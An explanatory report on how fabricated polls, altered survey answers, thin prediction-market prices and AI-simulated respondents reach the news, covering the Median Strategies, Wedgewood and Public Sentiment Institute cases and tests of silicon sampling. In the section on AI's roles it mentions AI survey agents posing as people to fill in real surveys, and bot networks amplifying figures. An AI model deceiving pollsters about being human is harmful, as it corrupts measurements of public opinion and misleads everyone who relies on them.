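# Fake polls, pushed market prices and invented statistics: how AI-made numbers reach the news

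## What counts as a manufactured number, and how polls and market odds are made

Journalists report many numbers that they did not produce themselves, such as poll results, betting odds and survey findings, and they take most of them on trust. In August 2026 Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, wrote on social media that a new poll showed her re-election campaign "gaining momentum". The poll had her about 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that Median Strategies, the unknown firm behind the poll, admitted within days that the results were fake. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), the professional body for US pollsters, said that nobody had answered any questions.

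A manufactured number is a figure that someone invented, simulated without saying so, or deliberately distorted, and then presented as a measurement of the world. The clearest example is a fabricated poll, where someone publishes results without any interviews having taken place. People also use "fake poll" for something milder, or for a poll that simply turned out wrong, so this section separates four things.

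### Invention, simulation, contamination and honest error

An invented figure has no measurement behind it, however complete its documentation looks. The political scientist Michael Traugott describes an earlier case in *Reading the 2026 Polls* (2026), in which the firm Research 2000 issued results, a methodology section and a sample questionnaire without conducting interviews. The blog Daily Kos denounced the firm's polls as fraudulent in 2010.

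In an undisclosed simulation, the numbers come from a computer model, but the publisher doesn't say so. Some companies now ask a language model to simulate respondents instead of polling real people, a practice that Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling calls silicon sampling. The result is a manufactured number if the company calls it a survey of 1,000 adults, but not if the company says plainly that a model produced the answers, whether those answers are good or bad.

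Contaminated or altered measurements are harder to classify. In December 2023 a real online survey found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". When Pew, a nonpartisan research organization, asked randomly recruited people the same question in the same words, 3% of those under 30 agreed, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. The difference is probably due to bogus respondents, human or automated, who don't try to answer truthfully. The online survey is a borderline case because these respondents presumably wanted a reward and didn't care about the result. The definition clearly covers a poll that someone floods with answers to shift its result, a genuine result that someone edits before passing it on, and a market price that a trader pushes to make a point.

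Honest polls can also be wrong. National polls in 2020 overstated Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump by 3.9 points on average, the largest such error since 1980. Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (2026) reported back-to-back misses in the Democratic primaries for senator in Michigan and governor in Wisconsin. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) recounts that Median's invented figures put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in Wisconsin, which fitted a wider consensus that Hong was the clear favorite, but David Crowley won by half a point. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a poll is honest or invented, and an invented figure that happened to match the result would still be a manufactured number.

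### How a poll is made

A pollster needs a questionnaire, a sample of people, and a way to ask them the questions, whether by phone, online, by mail or in person. Of these, the choice of sample affects the poll's accuracy most, according to Keeter's *Polling course overview*, an introduction from Pew.

In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew starts from a list of all US home addresses, draws some at random and writes to them by post, so nobody can volunteer. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often after seeing an advertisement and usually for small payments. Such panels are much cheaper, and for a simple question put to all adults, such as whether they approve of the president, they can give results close to those of a random sample. They are less accurate for young adults and rare behaviors, partly because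 people can easily sign up under a false identity. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions to an opt-in sample of 11,114 American adults. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% gave a nearly impossible answer to at least one of the four questions.

Neither kind of sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. For example, people with college degrees are more willing to take polls than people without. Suppose graduates are 40% of a state's voters but 60% of those who responded. Each graduate's answer counts as 40/60, or about 0.67, and each non-graduate's as 60/40, or 1.5. If 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support a candidate, the raw result is 52% and the weighted one is 48%. Because the same interviews can put the candidate ahead or behind, it matters a great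 deal that pollsters explain how they weighted the answers. Bad weights can make the result far off even when the sample is random.

A published poll has three parts. The topline is the overall result, the crosstabs break it down by groups such as age or party, and the methodology statement explains how the poll was done. That statement should cover who ran and paid for the poll, which population it covers, how the pollster chose and reached people, how many answered and on what dates, and how the results were weighted. The pollster should also publish the full questions. The methodology section of the Los Angeles release was one sentence long, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'*. A short methodology section is weak evidence that a poll is fake, since many real pollsters disclose almost nothing.

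### The margin of error

A poll that interviews 500 people instead of everyone will be off by some amount through chance alone. The margin of error gives the usual range of that chance variation. If p is the share giving some answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of people in a simple random sample, then

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation of the sample's result, meaning the typical distance between it and the true share. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, which means that if a pollster ran the same poll 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within that margin of the true share. For n = 500 and p = 0.5, p(1 − p)/n is 0.25/500 = 0.0005, and its square root is about 0.0224. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. Because n is under the square root, a pollster has to interview four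 times as many people to halve the margin.

News reports often misapply the margin of error, which is for one candidate's share. The margin on the lead between two candidates is about twice as large, because a poll that overstates one candidate's share usually understates the other's by a similar amount. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a 5-point lead in a poll with a 3-point margin, where the candidate could be anywhere from 1 point behind to 11 points ahead. Margins for the subgroups in a poll's crosstabs are larger than for the full sample. A sample of 1,067 has a margin of 3 points, but a group that makes up 15% of it has only about 160 members and a margin of 8.

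Weighting also widens the margin. By a standard approximation, the weights in the graduate example would make 500 interviews about as precise as 429 unweighted ones, raising the margin from 4.4 points to 4.7. The formula covers only chance in sampling, so it leaves out errors from people the pollster could not reach, misleading questions, and wrong guesses about who will vote. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a 2016 study of 4,221 late-campaign polls that put the real margin at 6 to 7 points, while pollsters usually state about 3.

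The margin-of-error formula has no proper basis for an opt-in panel, because nobody knows each person's chance of ending up in the sample. AAPOR's *A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys* says that error margins should not accompany such polls. A correct margin doesn't show that a poll is real, because anyone can calculate it from a sample size alone. *Mysterious Polling Firm Closes After Releasing Fake Poll Results* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles release listed 560 voters and a margin of 4.1 points. The formula gives 4.1 for a sample of 560, whether or not anyone conducts the interviews.

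### From a market price to a probability

News outlets quote prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. Kalshi's *How to read probabilities* explains that a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 70 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is above 70% expects to gain by buying it, fees aside, and anyone who thinks the chance is lower expects to gain by buying the other side for 30 cents. Trading pushes the price toward a level where buyers on each side balance. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* therefore treats a 70-cent price as a 70% chance, as does much news coverage.

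Kalshi displays the price of the last trade as the chance that an event will happen, so the percentage is more accidental than it looks. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a market on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. The last trade had been at 28 cents, so the site showed 28%. Buying "Yes" at that moment cost 32 cents, and only $33.60 worth was on offer at that price. One small purchase would have moved the displayed chance from 28% to 32% without any news about inflation.

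Even a settled price may differ from traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a result by the economist Charles Manski that if traders are indifferent to risk and stake all they have, a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p². At a price of 70 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 49% to 91%. Other economists have shown that the price equals the average belief under different assumptions, with more cautious traders and beliefs spread evenly around the middle. How closely the price matches the average belief therefore depends on facts about the traders that readers can't see from the price.

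Market prices have been more accurate than this theory might suggest. Across more than 300,000 Kalshi prices, Bürgi and colleagues found that events happened roughly as often as the prices implied, although long shots were overpriced, and people who bought contracts for under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political markets are too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecast it examined for the national presidential race was more accurate than every model based on polls. It also found that markets on individual House districts, which ran for six days on Kalshi with little trading, did worse. Many markets are small. The median Kalshi contract in Bürgi and colleagues' data attracted $8,982,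 counting both sides. In a thin market, one with so few standing orders that a small trade moves the price, the percentage may reflect one person's purchase.

### From release to news report

A pollster usually first publishes a poll as a release of a few pages on its website and social media account. Accounts that collect polls repost it. Poll aggregators, which gather polls from many firms and usually average them, may add it to their tables. Campaigns promote the results they like, reporters write them up, and readers share the articles. The order varies, and a number can skip a stage. Major aggregators, including those of The New York Times and RealClearPolitics, left out the Los Angeles figures, but they still reached the California Post, local television and radio stations, and the mayor's campaign.

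A number can look sounder each time someone repeats it. Median had 21 followers on X, but when Spencer Pratt, who had lost in the mayoral primary, shared the California Post's article to mock the result, his post got 38,000 likes within days. The campaign's spokesman later said its leadership had read the pollster's memo and judged the poll legitimate because "multiple news outlets" had reported on it, according to LAist's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026). At least some of the press coverage had relied on the release.

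AI can do several separate jobs along this route:

- It can write the paperwork: the memo, the questionnaire, the methodology statement, and the website of a firm that barely exists. Research 2000 produced most of this before language models could.
- It can generate the data, either as the answers of simulated respondents or as a file made to look like the records of real interviews.
- An AI survey agent, a program built on a language model, can fill in a genuine survey while posing as a person. SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* counts such bots among bogus respondents, next to careless or dishonest humans. Here the pollster may be a victim.
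- Networks of automated accounts can amplify a number once it is out. Axios describes marketers who pay for account networks to create buzz around songs and films, until recommendation algorithms pick it up and real attention follows.
- Chatbots can repeat the figure to people who ask about a race. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, looked for the polls of Wedgewood, a firm that admitted in October 2026 to fabricating data, in the answers of seven chatbots and search services. It found them in 869 answers about 15 of the 63 races it was tracking. None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website; most cited the tables of poll aggregators.

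## Invented polling firms and altered polls

Two American polling firms admitted in 2026 that they had made up their results. Median Strategies lasted about two weeks in August and published polls of three races. Wedgewood Polls operated from June to October, answered questions about its methods, raised money from the public and got its numbers into several of the best-known polling averages. A third firm, The Public Sentiment Institute, interviewed voters in Florida but changed some of their answers. Median's creator used AI to build a website, which is the only use of AI that anyone has shown in the three cases.

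### Median Strategies

In early August, Median introduced itself as the cure for polling's "credibility problem" and said it had no partisan clients or campaign money, according to Peoples and colleagues. It released three polls. Two gave big leads to Francesca Hong in Wisconsin and Karen Bass in Los Angeles. Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls* reports that the third gave the Republican incumbent, Joe Lombardo, a 5-point lead in the Nevada governor's race.

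The Wisconsin poll looked ordinary. Bruce Murphy pointed out in the local news outlet Urban Milwaukee that more reputable polls had found a similar lead. Neither it nor the Nevada poll drew much reaction, although a popular account that collects polls on X reposted the Nevada one. The Los Angeles poll was surprisingly good for Bass, who had a low approval rating and had suffered recent setbacks on homelessness, as the nonprofit news organization CalMatters noted. This was the poll that news outlets and the mayor's campaign repeated. Three polls are too few to establish a rule, but a candidate's staff have an obvious reason to spread a result that is both surprising and flattering.

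The three-page Los Angeles release credited Bass's lead to people who had voted for Spencer Pratt in the primary, of whom "85.23%" now backed Bass, according to NOTUS. A share that high was possible, since Pratt's voters had only two Democrats to choose between in the runoff, but the sample was too small to justify two decimal places. Pratt won about a quarter of the primary vote, so a sample of 560 would include roughly 140 of his supporters, giving a margin of error of about 6 points. Real pollsters sometimes print meaningless decimals too, so the figure was a reason to ask questions but didn't prove the poll was fake. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, a poll aggregator and election-analysis site, asked Median questions, got no reply and left its polls out.

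Median kept posing as a real polling firm after Hong lost in Wisconsin. It conceded that "we got Wisconsin wrong", according to The Daily Beast's *Polling Firm Reveals Bonkers Reason for Shutdown*, and on August 12 it promised on X to keep refining its methods. On August 17, after repeated questions from Noah Goldberg, who covers City Hall for the Los Angeles Times, Median told the paper that the results were fake and replaced its website with a notice withdrawing them. It described itself as a "short-term social experiment" on whether supposed polling could spread without anyone verifying it. In November Raman beat Bass by about 10 points.

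The Guardian found the person responsible three days after the retraction. Domain-registration and other web records led its reporters to a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in the name of Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent college graduate. Prakash told the paper that he had built the website with AI and run Median by himself. He denied taking money for the project or trading on prediction markets, and he apologized to the Bass, Raman and Hong campaigns. Berkemeyer reports in *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats* that Prakash was partly motivated by frustration with polls of Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, which had greatly overstated Abdul El-Sayed's margin of victory. Inventing a poll tests whether people check their sources, but it doesn't help explain why honest polls miss.

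Some sources get details of the case wrong. The firm was Median, and the Wisconsin contest was for governor. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) once calls the firm "Medium Strategies", and the blog of the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies calls it "Meridian Strategies" and describes the contest as a Senate primary.

### Wedgewood Polls

Wedgewood started two months before Median and put far more effort into looking legitimate. Soon after the firm appeared in June, FiftyPlusOne asked about its background and methods. Wedgewood replied by email, identifying its leadership and describing its starting capital and plans. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, write that the firm gave them two names, Jack Sims and Andrew Prater. They independently confirmed that Sims had worked in polling before and reviewed the firm's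 methodology statement in detail. Nothing seemed unusual to them at the time, because pollsters do sometimes leave a firm, set up their own and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation. Wedgewood also answered questions from The New York Times about who the pollsters were, how they drew, contacted and weighted their samples, and where the money came from.

Greene (2026) reported in Time that the Times went on to cite about 15 Wedgewood polls between June and October. Newsweek, MS NOW and Politico also used the firm's numbers, and FiftyPlusOne added the polls to its database. *How Wedgewood’s sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026) reports that Decision Desk HQ and Silver Bulletin, the forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, included the polls in their averages.

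Many of the polls covered closely followed races. In late June, Wedgewood published a poll of Michigan's Democratic Senate primary that put the state senator Mallory McMorrow in single digits. McMorrow later dropped out and said the poll had hurt her campaign. (Greenwood mistakenly has her running for governor.) Wedgewood also polled Mississippi's Senate race, which had drawn few other polls. Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls*, by its founder Josh Marshall, notes that the firm appeared to have the only independent poll of that race, and the only poll of any kind there since August. An invented result is less likely to be caught in a race like that, because there are no other recent polls to compare it with, and it also matters more.

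Some people distrusted Wedgewood. Urban Milwaukee had written about the firm in early July, after its Wisconsin poll put Hong at 30%. When Median collapsed in August, Murphy complained that the Median hoax was getting national attention while Wedgewood, "a shady outfit", was getting hardly any. Wedgewood kept publishing for another two months.

Wedgewood also advertised for sponsors on X and raised money for a Nebraska poll through the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. One donor was Zachary Donnini, the head of data science at the aggregator VoteHub, who says he gave his own money to support young pollsters. His donation is a fair sign of how convincing Wedgewood was, since he evaluates polls for a living.

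On October 15 Wedgewood sent FiftyPlusOne the raw data from a survey, including the individual answers. Sharing raw data looks honest, but it also let FiftyPlusOne's analysts test the data, and they have since confirmed that it was fraudulent. An anonymous source had also contacted them about the firm. On October 20 they asked Wedgewood to comment by midnight on an article due the next day. Wedgewood replied privately with an obscenity and the name of someone who had nothing to do with FiftyPlusOne. Minutes later it posted a public statement admitting that it had fabricated its data.

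Raw Story's *Pollster scrambles amid looming investigation exposing their whole operation* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The statement's anonymous writers said they had worked in polling and had wanted to find out how easily a made-up firm could gain a following. Their answer was "Far too easy". They listed the aggregators that had accepted their numbers and blamed "a systemic breakdown in media vetting and data aggregation". They then deleted the statement and their X account, and emails to the firm started to bounce.

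The statement made an exception for the Nebraska poll, which Wedgewood said was real and served as a "real baseline to compare against synthetic data". Only the firm's word supports this, and there are two reasons to doubt it. Donors had paid for the Nebraska poll, and Marshall points out that raising money online for a fake poll could be wire fraud, whereas it isn't clear that publishing one breaks any law. Wedgewood therefore had a strong reason to call this poll genuine whether or not it was. The scientific rationale is also weak. A real poll in Nebraska doesn't measure opinion in Michigan or Mississippi, and if the aim was to see whether people treat real polls differently from invented ones, a single real poll is hardly enough for a comparison. Still, the claim could be true, since people with experience in polling would have known how to buy a real sample, and they had some money to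 do it.

### Were they experiments?

Median and Wedgewood gave nearly the same excuse. Prakash has the stronger case for it, because he ended the project within about two weeks and described what he had done once The Guardian had traced the site to him. But when Wisconsin voted, which was a natural time to reveal the hoax, he apologized for a polling miss instead. CalMatters wrote that it was unclear whether Median would have come clean without pressure from journalists. Mindy Romero, who directs the Center for Inclusive Democracy, told CalMatters that reputable researchers don't run this kind of experiment because they have to consider the harm they might do.

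Wedgewood's claim is much weaker. It confessed within hours of learning that an investigation was about to appear, and Cooper Burton, one of the investigators, called the confession an attempt to save face. It had left its numbers uncorrected through several primaries, until two weeks before the general election, and had taken money from strangers. It also deleted what it had, though an experimenter would normally want to publish the results.

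Wedgewood also announced the wrong result. It blamed aggregators for failing to check, but FiftyPlusOne and the Times had both checked, and Wedgewood had answered them in bad faith. At most, its four months of fake polls tested whether questions can stop a firm that is prepared to lie in reply. After Median's collapse, Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues that Median might have got past her if it had come up with plausible answers. By then Wedgewood had been giving her plausible answers for about two months.

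If the firms weren't experiments, the obvious alternative motives are money and politics. The price of a contract on Bass winning rose by about two cents after her post about the Median poll, and Roth Smith, a pollster, writes that many people suspect both firms of publishing polls to profit from such movements. On the night Wedgewood confessed, Marshall reported one theory that somebody was trying to game the betting sites and another that a Republican operative in Florida was trying to boost left-wing candidates in Democratic primaries. His hunch was that the motive was political, with some betting on the side, and he told readers to treat all of it as tentative.

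Nobody has established who ran Wedgewood. In their follow-up article *More pollster funny business uncovered by FiftyPlusOne*, Radcliffe, Morris and Burton refer cautiously to "individuals claiming to work for" the firm. They also discuss SoCal Strategies, which they describe as an associated pollster. Their anonymous source on Wedgewood had also cast doubt on some of SoCal's polls, though not all of them. On October 20 they interviewed a person affiliated with SoCal, who promised a statement. By October 22 it had not arrived, and SoCal's website, X account and newsletter were offline. Chastain (2026), in *SoCal Strategies Drops Offline After Questions Emerge About Wedgewood Polls Ties*, calls a connection between the two disappearances possible, which seems about right. The timing is suspicious, but a firm can also take down its website because of sudden bad publicity. Wedgewood's purpose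 was still unclear when Greenwood wrote about it on October 23.

### The Public Sentiment Institute

Unlike an invented firm, the Public Sentiment Institute (TPSI) surveyed real voters, in Florida's Republican primary for governor. It then decided that some of them couldn't have meant the answers they gave.

FiftyPlusOne started looking into TPSI in August 2026 for a different reason, a tip that the firm was publishing polls for one of the candidates, James Fishback, without naming him as the client. Public spending records showed that Fishback's campaign had paid TPSI $1,575 on June 9 for "Polling/survey". TPSI published polls of the race on June 10 and June 30 and named no sponsor for either. When it published a third poll on August 13, it stated that no candidate had sponsored, commissioned or paid for the research. That could be true of the August poll, but the release left out that Fishback's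 campaign had paid the firm two months earlier.

FiftyPlusOne had already drafted its article when TPSI published a review of its own Florida polls, which had overstated Fishback's support by a wide margin. TPSI blamed two errors. First, it had expected far too many young people to vote. This was a bad guess but a legitimate kind of guess, since every election pollster has to predict turnout. Second, it had reassigned votes. Its data showed Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor, in the twenties, which the firm thought was too high. Suspecting a fault in the panel it surveyed by text message, it picked out Collins supporters whose profiles it thought resembled those of another candidate's supporters and "leaned" them toward Fishback. TPSI wrote that it had "reallocated real support away from a candidate".

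TPSI's adjustment counts as fabrication because it changed people's answers, and selected which ones to change by looking at the candidate. Pollsters routinely adjust their data by weighting, which changes only how much each answer counts, by a rule that applies to everyone in a group whichever candidate they chose. In normal polling, "leaning" means asking undecided voters which way they lean and counting their replies, but the people TPSI "leaned" had already picked a candidate.

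It takes few changed answers to move a poll a long way, because each one both subtracts from one candidate and adds to another. Suppose that a poll of 500 people has Collins at 24% and Fishback at 10%. Moving 25 people, or 5% of the sample, makes it 19% to 15%, and a 14-point gap becomes a 4-point gap. (These are illustrative figures, not TPSI's.)

Collins's vote share was in the mid-20s and Fishback's was 10%, according to Strength In Numbers (2026), the newsletter of FiftyPlusOne's G. Elliott Morris. TPSI's unaltered data had therefore been about right on Collins, but the firm discarded that result because it didn't believe it.

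It is harder to say whether TPSI did so for its client's sake. TPSI says it made an honest mistake about data quality. FiftyPlusOne considers the decision more questionable because of the payment, and notes that the change appears to have boosted the candidate who paid. Both may be right, since it's easier to believe that data are wrong when they disappoint a customer. TPSI volunteered the information, which counts somewhat in its favor, but by then the election result had made its error plain and FiftyPlusOne had been asking about its clients. When asked about the findings before publication, TPSI said that it was committed to transparency and eager to clarify any inaccuracies. FiftyPlusOne removed all of TPSI's polls from its site and permanently banned the firm, along with any future firm that the same people start or run.

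FiftyPlusOne suspended a second firm, Patriot Polling, in the same article. Fishback's campaign had paid the firm's chief executive $1,500 for "Polling" in January. Twelve days later, the firm published a poll of the race with no named sponsor and a memo favorable to Fishback. Patriot Polling didn't answer questions about this. Nobody has accused it of changing answers. Readers have reason to distrust a poll with a hidden client, but its numbers may still accurately record what people said.

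An altered poll is probably harder for an outsider to notice than an invented one, because the firm exists, its staff answer the phone, and the interviews took place on the dates it gives. FiftyPlusOne learned about the reassigned votes only because TPSI wrote about them, so outsiders have no good way to estimate how many other pollsters have reassigned votes without disclosing it.

### Earlier hoaxes, and what AI changed

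People passed off doubtful polls as real ones long before they had language models to help. In 2017 an unknown group called Delphi Analytica released a poll that had the musician Kid Rock leading in a possible race for the Senate in Michigan. Some observers suspected that people who bet on politics were behind it and wanted to move prices. The statistician Andrew Gelman reported a guess by the journalist Harry Enten that the numbers were raw output from a cheap Google survey. If so, Delphi Analytica presented a crude measurement as a serious poll, which is a lesser offense than inventing one. Gelman compared it to a poll he had written about in 2008, from a consulting company called Prince & Associates. The Wall Street Journal had covered that poll, but nobody ever produced evidence that its sample was representative, or even existed.

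In August 2022, a high-school student from Connecticut opened a Twitter account for an invented pollster, Carleton Polling, and posted a fake poll. Doug Mastriano, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, promoted it. Crooks and Liars (2022) reports that Mastriano and his adviser Jenna Ellis left their posts up for five days, even as it became clear that the poll was fake. The student said he was testing whether Republicans attack established pollsters over bad results while promoting dubious polls that favor them. Mastriano was his first subject, and one Republican candidate isn't enough to show that the parties behave differently. The student fooled a major party's nominee for governor with little more than a new Twitter account, three months before ChatGPT was released.

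AI's only known contribution to Median was the website. The summary above Berkemeyer's article describes Prakash as creating Median "alone with artificial intelligence", which could suggest that a model produced the polls, but the article itself mentions AI only in connection with the website. It isn't known whether Prakash made up the percentages and wrote the memos himself or asked a chatbot for them. He could easily have done it by hand, because the releases contained a few pages of text and a few dozen numbers at most, and neither the campaign nor the news outlets that repeated them inspected them closely.

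There is no evidence that Wedgewood used AI, though it might have used a language model to write its memos, simulate its respondents or draft its replies to the Times. Its statement referred to "synthetic data", which people now often use to mean the output of language models, but the term is older and covers any data generated instead of measured, including random numbers from a spreadsheet. TPSI's review describes people making a bad decision about their own data, and AI plays no part in that account.

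Strength In Numbers argues that AI tools now make it trivial for a young programmer to fabricate the paperwork for a release, and even the toplines and crosstabs. That is a judgment about the tools and not a finding about Median, but it seems right. Convincing crosstabs used to take some care, since the figures for men and women, or for Democrats and Republicans, have to add up to the overall result. Software can now do both the arithmetic and the writing in a few minutes. Prakash concluded that a fake poll spreads easily "if you just make it look a bit pretty", which AI can do well with little effort.

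Median looked professional but didn't get into the major polling averages. Wedgewood did, because it also answered the people who wrote to it and named someone whose polling career FiftyPlusOne could confirm. Of these two things, a language model could have produced only the answers.

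## Simulated respondents reported as public opinion

Wedgewood called its invented figures "synthetic data", and several companies openly sell simulated respondents under nearly the same name. Unlike Wedgewood's figures, the simulated answers come from a procedure that researchers can test, and on some questions they are close to real poll results.

### How a simulated poll is made

The simplest method needs only a list of people's characteristics and access to a language model. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, started with 1,500 American adults who had answered a real survey for Verasight, a survey company, in June 2025. He turned each person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and politics into a profile of a few sentences. One profile described a 61-year-old white woman in Florida, a moderate with a bachelor's degree. Morris sent the model each profile with a question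 and a list of permitted answers, and told it to return the answer this person would most likely give. He then weighted the simulated answers the same way as the real ones.

Asking a model for each respondent's most likely answer distorts the results. If 70% of people with some profile approve of the president, the model should return "approve" for all of them, which turns 70% into 100%. It will also almost never return "don't know", because that is rarely anyone's most likely answer. Newer methods instead ask for the probability of each answer and average those probabilities.

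Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to build the strongest version they could, again for Verasight. They drew 1,000 anonymous records of adult citizens from a Census Bureau survey. That survey doesn't cover politics, so they used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 give probabilities for the answers to 16 questions, and weighted the results to match the population. In one variant they also asked the model for the national result directly, and moved the simulated total halfway toward it by multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor. If that moves a simulated person at 50% to 55%, it moves one at 90% to only about 92%.

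Simulating respondents produces a file with a row for each simulated person and a column for each question, like the file from a real poll. Ordinary polling software can turn it into toplines and crosstabs. But everything in the file comes from the model's training text, older surveys, or the researchers' instructions. For example, Morris and colleagues told the model that "don't know" should get 18% to 35% on obscure policy questions. That instruction is sensible, but it makes the share of undecided people partly the researchers' own assumption.

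The software also prints a margin of error, which is meaningless here. By the usual formula, increasing the number of respondents from 500 to 5,000 cuts the margin from 4.4 points to 1.4. When Morris and colleagues made the same increase with simulated respondents, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because every simulated person shares the model's mistakes. After the simulation company Aaru wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win in 2024, co-founder Cameron Fink said "we're within the margin of error — so we did well", according to Al-Sibai's *Political Pollsters Are Trying to Save Money by Polling AI*. Fink was right that one close election can't discredit a nearly even forecast, but Aaru hadn't sampled anyone, so no margin of error applied to its forecast.

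### The Axios correction

In March 2026 Heartland Forward, a nonprofit in Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve the US maternal mortality rate. It had commissioned research from Aaru. Its press release (Heartland Forward, 2026) describes a "poll" with "respondents" and reports what "Americans" think. Near the end, it says Aaru used a "large-scale simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a modern kind of survey.

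The results sheet, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), gives many figures to one decimal place and breaks them down by race, gender and region. Its last section says that Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals" and that its approach, unlike polling, isn't subject to bias. Simulated people don't get tired or try to please an interviewer, but they inherit the biases of the model and its data. Some of the figures describe experiences rather than opinions. According to the sheet, nearly 60% of respondents reported that they or someone close to them had had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The estimate could be about right, but the respondents were simulated, so no one had reported these experiences.

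On March 19 Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, who founded the center behind the campaign. The article, *Olivia Walton* (2026), cites Aaru's findings that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". The results sheet showed slim majorities trusting physicians (52.6%) and nurses (52.1%), specifically as messengers on maternal health. The article originally didn't mention that the findings came from a simulation. Axios later described Aaru in the text as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change.

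The case became widely known through a New York Times essay by Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*. They write that the findings "were made up". They are right that no people were surveyed, but the phrase is a little unfair to Aaru if it suggests that someone simply chose the numbers.

Four months later the campaign commissioned a poll of real people. The poll covered 1,001 registered voters, and 13 of its 15 policy proposals got at least 80% support, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). In the simulation, three policies had between 75% and 80% support. Maternal health policies were popular in both, which few people would have doubted, but the two used different questions and different populations, so the poll doesn't confirm any particular simulated figure.

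### How accurate the simulations are

The usual measure of error is the gap between the simulated and real percentages for each answer, averaged over the answers. In Morris's first test, the best model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 39% of people approving of Trump, 60% disapproving and almost nobody unsure. The real figures were 42%, 55% and 3%, so the gaps were 3, 5 and 3 points. With strong and mild opinions counted separately, the average error was 4 points. GPT-4o mini was the most accurate of the six OpenAI models Morris compared, and the worst was off by 23 points.

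Larger errors in subgroups partly cancelled out in the total. The model had 85% of Black respondents disapproving of Trump, when 70% actually did. The original report gave an average subgroup error of 8 points. *Synthetic Data vs Real Human Responses to Your Questions* (Morris and Leff, 2026) put it at 10, with errors of up to 30 points in the smallest groups. Some of this is chance variation in the real survey. If about 180 of the 1,500 people were Black, the margin of error for that group would be nearly 7 points, and for a group of 30 people it would be around 18. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap for Black respondents, but it could explain a good part of the 30-point errors in the smallest groups.

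The model did worst on a newer question, about limiting local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. In the real survey, 28% were in favor, 43% were against and 29% didn't know. The simulation had 59% in favor, 41% against and nobody unsure, so it was wrong about which side had more support.

Verasight's later tests of newer models had mixed results. Using GPT-5 and adding information about each person made some answers more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2, tested on 52 questions that were mostly not about politics, was off by 14.5 points on average. The more elaborate method with GPT-5.4 had an average error of 6.6 points. It was off by 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 on which party people wanted to vote for in congressional elections, and errors of that size are about what one would expect from a real poll of 1,000 people. But it was off by 12.8 points on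 how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela, which took place after the model's training.

So the method works best on questions that pollsters already ask every week, where a simulation is least needed. Even these results depended on 15,000 real interviews, which Morris and colleagues say would cost around $65,000 to $70,000.

The GPT-5.4 simulation was still weak on subgroups. It made Democrats and Republicans too similar, with an average error of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a study for Pew, instead found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The direction of the error seems to depend on the setup, so readers can't easily correct for it.

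Verasight sells surveys of real people, which gives it a commercial reason to find fault with simulations, but other researchers have also found problems. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole respondents instead of single answers. Using answers to 100 questions, they measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated respondent and to the most similar other real person. They then took the ratio of the two distances for the people with the poorest matches, which should be about 1 if the simulated sample is as good as another human one.

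Six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. A method that drew each answer at random in the correct overall proportions, ignoring the person's other answers, scored 1.16 and 1.25. The random method had an advantage because it used the real proportions, and some larger models roughly matched it. Still, a simulation can get the overall percentages right on every question while its simulated people hold combinations of views that hardly anyone holds. That is a serious problem for a claim that people who believe one thing also believe another, though it matters little for a single headline percentage.

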